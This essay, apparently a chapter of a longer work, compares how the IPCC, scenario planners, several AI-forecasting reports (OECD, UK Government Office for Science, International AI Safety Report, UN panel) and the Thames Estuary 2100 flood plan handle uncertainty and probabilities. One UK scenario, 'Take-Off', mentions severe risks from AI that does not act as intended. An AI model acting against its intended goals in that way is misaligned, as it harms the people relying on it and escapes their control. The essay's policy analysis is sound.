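The other scale measures confidence in five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. Confidence is separate from probability. Someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone who knows nothing about a football match might also say 50%, but with very low confidence.

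The IPCC sometimes needs both its likelihood and confidence scales in one sentence. One caption originally gave the very likely range for climate sensitivity as 2 to 5 °C, and the IPCC later corrected it to add high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper limit. This is useful to a government worried about the worst outcomes, since it shows that the evidence for the upper limit is weaker. But the IPCC offers no rule for turning "a 5% chance of more than 5 °C, with medium confidence" into a number that can be used in a calculation.

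The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the likelihood terms as the IPCC intends. In an experiment published in 2009, volunteers read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and wrote down the probability they thought each conveyed. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the official definitions, for both "very likely" and "very unlikely". This happened even among volunteers who could look at the definitions. A 2014 study with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, found the same pattern.

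A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70% will think there is a 30% chance that the true value of climate sensitivity lies outside 2 to 5 °C, three times the intended figure. Budescu's team also tested printing the numbers next to the words each time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". This brought readers' answers closer to the definitions, though many still fell outside them. In its 2021 summary, the IPCC instead explained the terms in a footnote, where many readers will miss them.

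### Scenario planning from Kahn to Shell

For future emissions, the IPCC adopted scenarios, a method that military planners had developed. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold. There had never been a war between nuclear powers, so he had no past cases from which to calculate probabilities. Kahn called these accounts scenarios, a word from the film industry, and later wrote them about economies and societies too.

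The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in business. In the early 1970s a planning team that included Pierre Wack doubted the usual forecast of steadily growing demand and cheap oil, and asked managers to imagine that the exporting countries restricted supply. Arab producers did so in October 1973, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's managers had at least thought about such a shock. This is thin evidence for the method, because it is one success, told largely by people who worked on it, and nobody has counted the companies whose scenarios missed the shock.

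Planners begin with a decision and look for the driving forces that are important to it and hard to predict. An oil company considering a refinery in 1972 might have asked whether exporters would limit supply and whether industrial economies would keep growing quickly. The possible answers give four combinations. The planners write a story for each, working out prices and demand, and drop any that is inconsistent. Then they test their plans against every remaining story. A refinery built for one kind of crude oil might earn most if supply is plentiful and growth is fast, but run at half capacity after a shock. A refinery that can switch between kinds of oil costs more but stays profitable in all four.

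The stories show how each plan could fail, but not which plan to choose. If the flexible refinery costs $100 million more and would save $500 million after a shock, it is worth building only if the chance of a shock is above 20%. The company needs to judge whether the chance is that high, but it doesn't need an exact probability.

### Forty scenarios and no probabilities

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century, which Nebojsa Nakicenovic and colleagues had produced with six computer models. They grouped the scenarios into four stories, which differed in whether countries grew closer together or further apart and whether they put economic growth or the environment first. None included new climate policies. The team refused to call any scenario the most likely, and held that nobody could assign probabilities to them.

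Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in Nature the following year. He argued that policymakers need to know how likely a dangerous outcome is, and that if experts don't tell them, they will estimate the probabilities themselves, with less knowledge.

Readers who accept all the science in the same report can still reach very different estimates of the chance of high warming, depending on how probable they think each emissions scenario is. In a hypothetical example, low, middle and high emissions would produce 2, 3 and 4 °C of warming if the climate sensitivity is 3 °C. Sensitivities of 2, 3 and 4 °C are equally probable, and warming rises in proportion to sensitivity. A reader who treats the three emissions scenarios as equally likely finds a 33% chance of at least 4 °C of warming. Another gives high emissions a 10% probability, divides the rest equally between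 the other two scenarios, and gets 22%. A third assumes that emissions will be high and gets 67%.

Scientists almost immediately assigned their own probabilities to the scenarios. In July 2001, two climate researchers treated 35 of them as equally likely to calculate the chances of different amounts of warming. That was a strong assumption, because the number of scenarios of each kind depended on what the modelling teams had chosen to run.

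Grubler and Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Nature, 2001) that probabilities of this kind aren't meaningful for human choices. Emissions depend on decisions that nobody has made yet, including some that people may make because they read the report, whereas climate sensitivity has one true value whatever people decide. They called for research on all the potential outcomes instead of guesses about the most likely one.

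Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) made a fuller argument in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They acknowledged the worry that officials would make their own, politically motivated estimates, but doubted that expert probabilities would prevent this, because officials tend to believe the experts whose numbers suit their values. They also feared that a published distribution would look more reliable than it was and encourage plans that were too narrow. They preferred to start from the available policies and ask how probable a bad future would have to be before a different policy became better, as in the refinery example. Engineers who plan for rising seas have developed this approach much further.

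Schneider's critics were right that any probabilities for emissions would have been unreliable. But "not meaningful" goes too far, since people give useful probabilities for elections, which are also human choices. The critics' argument applies better to governments negotiating a climate treaty than to a city planning a sea wall. The governments are helping to choose the world's emissions, so a forecast of their own choice is of little use to them. The city has almost no influence on those emissions and has to take some view of how high they will go, even if the report gives no probabilities.

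### How the highest pathway became "business as usual"

In 2011 scientists replaced the scenarios of 2000 with four "representative concentration pathways". The highest, RCP8.5, was named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra energy that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. It described a world with no climate policy, a fivefold increase in coal use and roughly a tripling of carbon dioxide emissions. According to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, the IPCC's 2013 report projected that RCP8.5 would cause about 4.3 °C of warming by the last two decades of the century.

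RCP8.5 represented roughly the 90th percentile of the published scenarios without climate policy. This percentile was based on the number of scenarios, so it would have fallen if modellers had published more scenarios with heavy coal use, even if nothing in the world had changed. It therefore did not imply a 10% chance that emissions would be higher than in RCP8.5 if governments did nothing.

Many writers nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reefs, used the label for a world without future efforts to cut emissions. RCP8.5 did assume no climate policy, but so did many scenarios with much lower emissions. A South Korean policy study, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, described RCP8.5 as what happens "if the current carbon dioxide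 emissions continue", although emissions would have had to triple. In the press, Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* said RCP8.5 was meant to show policymakers a "business as usual" world.

The Korean researchers estimated the benefit of climate policy by comparing a pathway that led to 2.8 °C of warming with RCP8.5, which led to 4.8 °C and was mistakenly labelled as the outcome without that policy. If the world without the policy would really have warmed by 3.5 °C, the policy would prevent 0.7 °C of warming, not 2 °C.

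As Schneider had predicted, readers who had no probabilities treated the most extreme of four pathways as the expected one. The scientists who developed the pathways had not said it was likely. Detlef van Vuuren of Utrecht University, one of the leading figures, told McSweeney and colleagues that it had "never been a likely outcome". In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

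Published probabilities might not have been accurate, however. In the decade before 2011, emissions had risen by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%, and clean energy was still expensive, so experts asked at that time could easily have given RCP8.5 too high a probability. But even a rough statement that RCP8.5 was a worst case, printed wherever it appeared, would have prevented most of the misuse.

### The case against RCP8.5 and the case for using it

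Critics first questioned the pathway's assumptions about coal. In 2017 two researchers argued that a fivefold increase in coal use was "exceptionally unlikely" and questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters urged scientists in *Nature* to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compared SSP5-8.5, the pathway's successor, with projections that did include probabilities. It put the chance of emissions in 2100 exceeding those in SSP5-8.5 at well below 1%. That estimate also depends on experts' judgements, but it would have to be too low by a very large factor for SSP5-8.5 to be the expected future.

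*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) made the main defence of RCP8.5. Total emissions up to then were within 1% of the pathway, and the paper concluded that it was the best match until mid-century under current and stated policies. The close match to 2020 is almost no evidence of how much coal will be used in 2100, because the four pathways started at the same level and had had little time to separate. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, the second lowest of the four.

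Researchers have good reasons to run RCP8.5 as a stress test, but not to call it business as usual. A very high scenario shows them which dangers appear only at high temperatures. Warming may also release more carbon from soils and forests than models assume, in which case lower emissions could cause the same warming. On RealClimate (2020), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the "business as usual" label but thought the change "not very substantive". He was probably right about studies of physical processes, but dropping the label would have changed the main result of the Korean study.

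The choice of baseline also affects how much progress the world seems to have made. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7 °C more warming by 2100 than current policies do, so anyone who uses it as the baseline will credit policy and technology with preventing 1.7 °C. Hausfather and colleagues instead use the average of the scenarios without climate policy, about 3.5 °C, and find that progress has prevented around 0.7 °C. Newspapers similarly overstated the delay to AGI when they measured it from Kokotajlo's mode.

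By 2021 the IPCC had partly accepted Schneider's objection and said that emissions as high as RCP8.5 had a low likelihood. It didn't give a number, but in 2000 it had refused to make this kind of judgement about human choices at all.

### "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!"

The misuse of RCP8.5 gave politicians a way to attack climate science more broadly. In 2018 the White House dismissed a report by 13 federal agencies partly because it included the pathway, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The press secretary called it "the most extreme version" and "not based on facts". In May 2025 an executive order listed the pathway among examples of misleading science. The order correctly stated that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as likely.

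A year later President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission, and replied that it does not own the scenarios, which come from an international group of researchers. The Australian reported that scientists had scrapped "apocalyptic forecasts". As with Britain's Covid scenarios, people mistook a worst case for a prediction, then blamed the researchers when it did not come true. This attack was harder to answer because scientists had made the same mistake first.

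### The new scenarios

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the scenarios that Trump was reacting to, in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. Climate modellers will run these seven scenarios for the IPCC's next report. The researchers left out emissions as high as those of SSP5-8.5, which they say have "become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. They also removed the most optimistic pathways, because emissions did not fall in the 2020s as those pathways had assumed.

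Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculated the warming from the final versions, released in September, with a simple climate model. These are four of the seven:

| Scenario | What it assumes | Median warming in 2100 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |
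| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.7 °C |
| Very low | Warming returns to about 1.5 °C by 2100 | 1.6 °C | 1.1–2.5 °C |

SSP5-8.5 reached 4.7 °C in the same model. The ranges in the last column cover only uncertainty about how the climate will respond. A reader can learn the chance of 4 °C if policies stay as they are, but not how likely policies are to stay that way. This missing probability matters less than it used to for the highest scenarios, because the medians of the high and medium scenarios are only 0.4 °C apart, while the range within each is more than four times that gap.

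Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities, because doing so would require methods and subjective judgements that researchers don't agree on. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", and call plausibility a subjective judgement too. They have therefore judged the probability of SSP5-8.5 negligible without saying how small it is. They also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. This gives readers a rough ranking by likelihood, which the scenarios of 2000 did not.

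The medium scenario is now the one that readers are most likely to mistake for a forecast. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that it "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario", since governments will probably change their policies during the next 75 years. Specialists also sometimes call scenarios forecasts. In September 2026, Hausfather and a journalist wrote in the New York Times that a new round of "forecasts" was alarming. The next day, in *Fool Us Once*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke objected that there were no new forecasts, only scenarios (Pielke 2026).

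Pielke also suspected that the high scenario would indirectly bring RCP8.5 back into use. He has some grounds for concern, because Hausfather and colleagues note that by 2150 the high scenario roughly matches the warming in RCP8.5. Writers can fairly make that comparison if they give the date, but without it readers will again mistake an extreme outcome for one expected this century.

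## The International AI Safety Report: from expert disagreement to scenarios

The International AI Safety Report is a rough equivalent of the IPCC for AI. Governments asked for this shared assessment of the evidence on advanced AI at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chairs the report. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. In each, the writers had to tell governments how fast AI might advance, a question on which contributors disagree.

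### Who controls the text

Governments nominate advisers to the report but do not approve its wording, whereas they approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Kenya, the European Union and the United Nations. The panel gives only technical feedback. AI companies, civil society groups and senior advisers also comment on drafts, and a team of more than 30 writers decides which comments to accept.

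The panel may once have had more influence. According to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, McDermid and colleagues, 2024), all 75 contributors, including panel members, shared full discretion over the interim version. The United States is not on the 2026 list of nominators, although American experts worked on the interim version, according to The Independent's *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*.

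The International AI Safety Report records disagreement in its text. On future capabilities, it states where experts disagree and outlines the reasoning on each side, but seldom gives the number of people who hold each view. Panel members cannot block a sentence they object to, but nobody has to endorse the whole report, because a disclaimer states that its contents do not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government.

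This makes it easier to include people who disagree. The senior advisers include Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology; Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the odds of extinction at 10% to 20%; and Dietterich, who declined to answer the AI Impacts survey. Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, was an informal reviewer.

The report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Choosing between these risks is a political decision, and governments that choose differently can still accept the same account of the evidence.

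### From "experts disagree" to scenarios

The UK government summarised the interim version by saying only that a wide range of futures seemed possible. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 was hardly more specific, stating that experts variously thought capabilities could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly". This was an honest account of the range of views, but it gave no dates or numbers, so almost any outcome short of a complete halt would have fitted it.

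AI was also advancing too quickly for a yearly report. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *International AI Safety Report*, the team issued a shorter "Key Update" on recent advances in capabilities in October 2025, and a second one, on safeguards, in November. The February 2026 edition still went out of date quickly. It estimated that AI could complete software tasks of up to about half an hour with 80% success, and projected that this would rise to several hours by 2027. A model passed three hours in May 2026.

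For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wanted to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. They write that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and that there is "little expert consensus" on which is most likely. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, for example, while AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it. They present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes these in full.

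In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025. Larger training runs stop producing more capable models, or investors stop paying for them, and nobody finds a breakthrough as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with airliner speeds, which rose quickly between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off. They also say that past trends make at least some useful new algorithms likely by 2030, which is a reason to doubt the scenario.

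The Progress Slows scenario assumes that scaling still improves AI but brings smaller gains each time, as happened with the search for new antibiotics after the 1960s. In this scenario, AI becomes a useful assistant for clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days, but it remains poor at learning new skills on the job.

The Progress Continues scenario requires computing power and data to keep growing without serious limits before 2030, and developers to overcome many of AI's present weaknesses, such as poor memory. AI can then complete many month-long projects on a computer with only general direction from people. The historical parallel is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years.

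In the Progress Accelerates scenario, there are also new breakthroughs, and AI increasingly helps develop better AI. By 2030 AI matches or exceeds people in most or all cognitive work, though robots lag behind. Many people would call this AGI, but Hobbs and colleagues reserve that name for a variant in which AI also matches people at physical tasks.

### How far apart the scenarios really are

Hobbs and colleagues also estimate the length of software task that AI will complete more than half the time by mid-2030. They measure length by how long a human expert would take.

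| Scenario | How quickly the task length doubles | Length by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Once more, then never | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Every seven months | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The last two rows look close together, but the assumptions behind them lead to very different results. If AI can handle tasks of length L₀ today, and the length doubles every d months, then after t months it can handle tasks of length

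L = L₀ × 2^(t/d)

If task length starts at two hours in October 2025 and doubles every seven months, L is about 565 hours after 57 months. This matches the 24 days in the table only if a day means 24 hours of work, so the task would take a person about 14 working weeks. If each doubling is 10% faster than the last, L is at least tens of thousands of hours, or more than a decade of one person's work, which a minister would not guess from the phrase "more than a month".

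Hobbs and colleagues decline to assign probabilities to the four scenarios because the future is too uncertain, and they conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four. But near the end of their paper, they report that the expectations for 2030 of the experts they consulted matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Some of these experts also considered a stall or an acceleration plausible.

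This is the closest thing to a set of weights in the OECD paper, but Bengio and colleagues left it out of their section on future capabilities, which only lists the four scenarios. They must have known about it, because seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed were the Safety Report's chair and senior advisers. The overlap also means that the two publications do not independently support the claim that all four scenarios are plausible.

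Bengio and colleagues do give some probabilities in the same section. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. Superforecasters gave 8%. These are rough odds for something like the Progress Accelerates scenario, but Bengio and colleagues don't make that connection.

### Britain's five scenarios

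The UK's Government Office for Science first developed its own AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* presents them as a way to find a course of action that can withstand a range of conditions, not as predictions.

More than 70 experts contributed. Officials chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They removed the inconsistent combinations, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, rather than the five most likely.

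The Government Office for Science updated the set in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*. It uses six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. Job losses had previously been part of adoption, but officials separated the two because many people can use a technology without losing their jobs to it.

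| Scenario | AI's abilities in 2030 | Other developments |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, little growth, and safeguards that contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Wide adoption, considerable job losses, and many harms that are hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, many new kinds of job, and mostly secure systems |
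| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses, and severe risks from AI that does not act as intended |

These scenarios are more useful to most departments than the OECD's, because they show that equally capable AI can have very different effects. They assume no new action by the British government, so that officials can use them to test possible policies. For instance, a team planning to retrain office workers might find that its courses work well in Slow Burn but train people for jobs that no longer exist in Transformation Economy. The team would learn that it needs an alternative plan, but not how much to spend on it.

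The Government Office for Science says that estimating likelihood is outside its scope. It still makes one such judgement by stating that "AI capabilities will continue to increase" and including no scenario in which progress stops. Four months earlier, the OECD had presented a stall as one of four plausible futures. British officials evidently thought a stall too unlikely to plan for, much as climate researchers dropped their highest emissions pathway without saying how unlikely it was.

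### The United Nations panel

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 members and a mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it. The panel's *Preliminary Report* is dated 1 July 2026. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs on fast-moving topics before its next annual report, which is due in time for a meeting in May 2027.

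The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) shows less of the disagreement about AI's future than the Safety Report does. It gives a single list of developments: larger models and early agents in the short term, networks of agents and AI that can reason about causes in the medium term, and AI that improves itself in the long term. The list has no dates, no probabilities and no scenario in which progress stalls, so a reader could easily take it for a forecast on which the panel agrees.

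The panel also uses a newer chart of METR's results, in which the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, rather than every seven months as in the OECD's scenarios. With 4.6 months, the formula above gives tasks of about 11,000 hours by mid-2030, 19 times as long as in Progress Continues. Both calculations assume only that the current trend continues, so the period used to measure that trend can affect the result more than the choice between two scenarios.

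The panel gives both a range and a median for AI's effect on total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses its workers and capital. The most conservative estimates have AI adding less than 1% over ten years. In one scenario of full automation, total output rises about tenfold. The median for the United States, from a large survey of economists and other forecasters, is roughly 1.2% a year by 2030. That is well above the most conservative estimates, which cover ten years rather than one, because 1.2% a year adds up to about 13% over a decade.

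It is also unclear what the 1.2% measures. The main text calls it AI's contribution, but a footnote calls it productivity growth, which would include everything else that makes the economy more efficient. If the footnote is right, the main text exaggerates the effect that forecasters expect from AI.

According to the same footnote, the vast majority of the experts' disagreement was within each scenario for AI progress, not between scenarios. A minister who knew how capable AI would become would therefore still face most of the disagreement about its economic effects.

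### How journalists and officials used them

At least some journalists reported the range of forecasts. The Independent put the experts' uncertainty in its headline on the interim report, and reported that they disagreed about how AI's capabilities would develop and how likely extreme risks were. The Northlines, a regional news site, reported that all four of the OECD's scenarios were plausible. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that governments were making decisions under great uncertainty, and quoted warnings from Bengio and Ressa.

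Three articles are too few to show what the press usually does, but these publications gave editors no central date for human-level AI to put in a headline, whereas the AI Impacts survey gave 2047. Leaving out a date protects readers from false precision, though a headline saying that experts are uncertain tells them very little.

A government decision that changed because of the scenarios is harder to find. Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser, writes in her foreword to the 2026 set that officials across government have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but she does not name a policy that changed as a result. A department can hold a workshop on five possible futures and still keep its original plan. Outsiders could judge the effect if departments published their plans from before and after such a test.

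### The scenarios and the events of 2026

The slowest scenario was already out of date when the OECD published it in February 2026. In Progress Stalls, AI can complete four-hour software tasks in 2030, but the Government Office for Science reports that METR's figure had reached about 12 hours by then. By the formula above, AI would not reach 12 hours until about April 2027 in Progress Continues, or about March 2027 in Progress Accelerates. The Office cautions that this measure covers one kind of task, at a success rate of only about 50%, and does not imply that AI is equally independent in other work.

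AI's mathematical results also ran ahead of the scenarios. In Progress Stalls, AI in 2030 can do some university-level mathematics but struggles with novel problems. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. In mathematics, this meets the 2030 standard in Progress Continues, where AI outclasses experts in many kinds of structured reasoning. METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research also fits the mechanism behind Progress Accelerates.

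This does not show that AI is on the fastest course in every respect. Hobbs and colleagues rate it on nine abilities, including social interaction and handling objects, and success in software and mathematics is weak evidence of progress in those two. Progress could also still stall, since they allow for rapid advances until 2027 followed by a plateau. But AI would then level off far above the abilities they described.

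In 2026, AI advanced faster in software than the OECD's experts had generally expected, which is a good argument for showing ministers the whole range of views. If the OECD had published only what its experts expected, governments would have prepared for progress to slow or continue. Hobbs and colleagues described Progress Accelerates as fully as the other scenarios, which kept a less common view in front of people who might otherwise have ignored it.

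They also gave as much space to a stall, which was a poor guide to the year ahead. A minister who treats the four scenarios as equally likely gives a stall a 25% chance, although nothing in the OECD's paper supports that number. Treating Britain's five scenarios the same way gives Take-Off a 20% chance, only because experts chose one scenario of that kind and two of each other kind. Suppose a £1 billion safety programme would save £5.5 billion, but only in Take-Off. It is worth the cost if the chance of Take-Off is above about 18%. At 20% the programme looks worthwhile, but if the experts had added a sixth scenario in which progress slows, the chance would seem to be 17% and the programme a waste of money.

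Many governments would probably never agree on probabilities, which is a reasonable defence of omitting them from a text that governments must approve. That defence is weak for the Safety Report, because its writers have the final word. Bengio and colleagues could privately ask every panel member and adviser how likely they think each scenario is, and print the range of answers next to it. If half of them gave "Progress Accelerates" less than 5% and a tenth gave it more than 60%, ministers would see both the minority's view and how small the minority was.

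## Flood defence on the Thames and AI policy: choosing plans that work in many futures

A minister who knows exactly how far experts disagree about AI still has to choose a policy. The engineers who protect London from the sea faced a similar problem in the 2000s, when projections of water levels for 2100 differed by metres. They wrote a plan that can change as the sea rises, rather than one based on a single projection.

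The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, opened in 1984, three decades after the flood of 1953 that led to it. Its designers relied on climate assumptions made in the early 1970s. Germany's agency for international cooperation, GIZ (2024), estimates that a major change to the defences takes 20 to 30 years, so officials had to revisit those assumptions long before the barrier wore out. They started the Thames Estuary 2100 project in 2003, and the government approved the resulting plan in 2012.

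### A plan that doesn't depend on one forecast

The project's scientists thought the sea would probably rise by 20 to 90 centimetres by 2100. They also considered an extreme case, with fast-melting polar ice and stronger storm surges, in which the highest water levels would rise by 4.2 metres. Later research led them to cut this to 2.7 metres. Defences built for a rise of 90 centimetres might have failed if the extreme case had happened, but building for 4.2 metres straight away might have wasted billions of pounds.

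The planners instead asked how high the water could rise before each defence stopped working, and what could replace it. Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* presents the project as a lesson for others. According to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, the planners designed four packages of measures for different amounts of sea-level rise. London can begin with a modest package and move to a more ambitious one later. The conference paper *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* charts one sequence as far as 2180. It begins with higher walls and an improved barrier, and ends with a barrage that would shut out the tide permanently.

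Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the dates at which the agency now expects the defences to reach their limits:

| Limit | Expected by | What must be ready by then |
|---|---|---|
| Walls downstream of the barrier no longer hold back storm tides | 2040 | Walls 30 to 60 cm higher |
| Some walls upstream no longer hold back regular high tides | 2050 | Walls about 50 cm higher |
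| The existing barrier no longer gives enough protection from storm tides | 2070 | An upgraded or new barrier |
| Some upstream walls are again too low | 2090 | Walls up to 50 cm higher again |
| Raising the upstream walls further would change the riverside too much | 2120 | A barrier with locks and a second set of gates |

If projections change, the agency will change when it builds the defences but not how high it builds them. Engineers who disagree about the sea level in 2100 can therefore agree on the height of the next wall and argue only about when to build it.

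They also don't have to agree yet on what should replace the barrier. The agency has seven options and must choose one by 2040. Four have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. The three with locks and a second set of gates are too expensive to justify under current projections, though the agency expects to need such a barrier by 2120 whichever option it chooses first.

To keep the choice open, the agency needs rights to land for every option until it decides, even though demand for land in the estuary is very high. The plan also does not protect everyone equally. In some outer marshes with few buildings, the agency will maintain the existing defences but accept more frequent flooding.

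### What the reviews changed

The Environment Agency checks a set of indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The 2021 review used ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people on the floodplain, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). The review found that the sea could rise by up to 1.15 metres by 2100 in the higher of the official climate scenarios.

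The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that sea level was rising about as fast as planners had expected, which gave them no reason to change the 2070 date for the barrier. The problem was how often the barrier had to close, which e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* puts at four times in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s and about 75 in each of the next two decades. Operators close the gates when they expect water to overtop the upstream walls, and sometimes when the river is in flood. Every closure leaves less time for maintenance. Higher upstream walls would let operators leave the gates open on more tides.

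The first full update of the plan, in 2023, therefore brought the deadline for raising the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists two other important changes. The agency must now choose the barrier's successor by 2040, ten years earlier than before, and it is again considering all the options. In 2012 it favoured only two, but their economic advantage has since shrunk. A planner who had bought land only for those two would now have fewer choices.

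### When a trigger comes too late

In August 2026 senior Environment Agency officials told the Financial Times that the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates were closing more often than expected. On the record, the agency said only that it was assessing options. The Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. In *Before the flood*, the oceanographer Ivan Haigh had already said he was fairly confident that the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, provided the agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and eventually raised London's walls.

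If the officials are right about both the date and the building time, the agency should choose a replacement between 2020 and 2030. If it chooses in 2040 and building takes 30 years, the upper estimate, London could wait until 2070 for the new barrier. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some in the agency also doubt whether the upstream walls are feasible, because so many landowners have to take part.

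A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response. If water rises at a steady rate, the rule is

trigger level = level at which the defence fails − (rate of rise × time needed to respond)

Suppose a barrier fails after a further 90 centimetres of sea-level rise, a replacement takes 30 years, and the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year. Work has to begin when the sea has risen 60 centimetres. If the sea then rises by 1.5 centimetres a year, it reaches 90 centimetres after 20 years, and London has no adequate barrier for a decade. Planners who disagree about the rate should therefore set the trigger using one of the faster rates they consider plausible. Adaptive plans still need forecasts, but for a few decades ahead rather than a century.

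### Robust decision-making

The Thames planners compared a small number of packages. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, sets out robust decision-making, a method for testing plans by computer against thousands of futures. Planners using it start from a plan and look for the futures in which it fails, instead of agreeing on a forecast and then looking for the best plan for it, as planners usually do.

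1. Analysts and decision-makers list their options, the uncertainties they can't control, the models that connect options to results, and the measures of success.
2. A computer runs each option through many futures, which combine the uncertainties in different ways.
3. The analysts look for conditions that the failures have in common.
4. They improve the option, often by adding a measure that starts only if those conditions appear, and test it again.
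5. The decision-makers compare the remaining options and judge whether the conditions that still cause failure are likely enough to worry about.

A computer can do most of the third step. Suppose a water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures. A search finds that 180 of the futures combine low rainfall with fast population growth, and that the plan fails in 150 of those. This combination accounts for 75% of the failures, and the plan fails in 83% of the futures that have it. Scenario planners choose their scenarios before they test a plan, whereas this method uses the test results to find the scenarios worth discussing.

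The US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River used the method in a 2012 study, with RAND's help. They combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs to make 23,508 futures. One measure of success was whether Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, stayed above 1,000 feet.

Lake Mead usually fell below that level in futures where the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and the flow during one eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The historical average was about 15 million, so the system was vulnerable even without a severe change in the climate. People who disagreed about climate models could still accept that finding.

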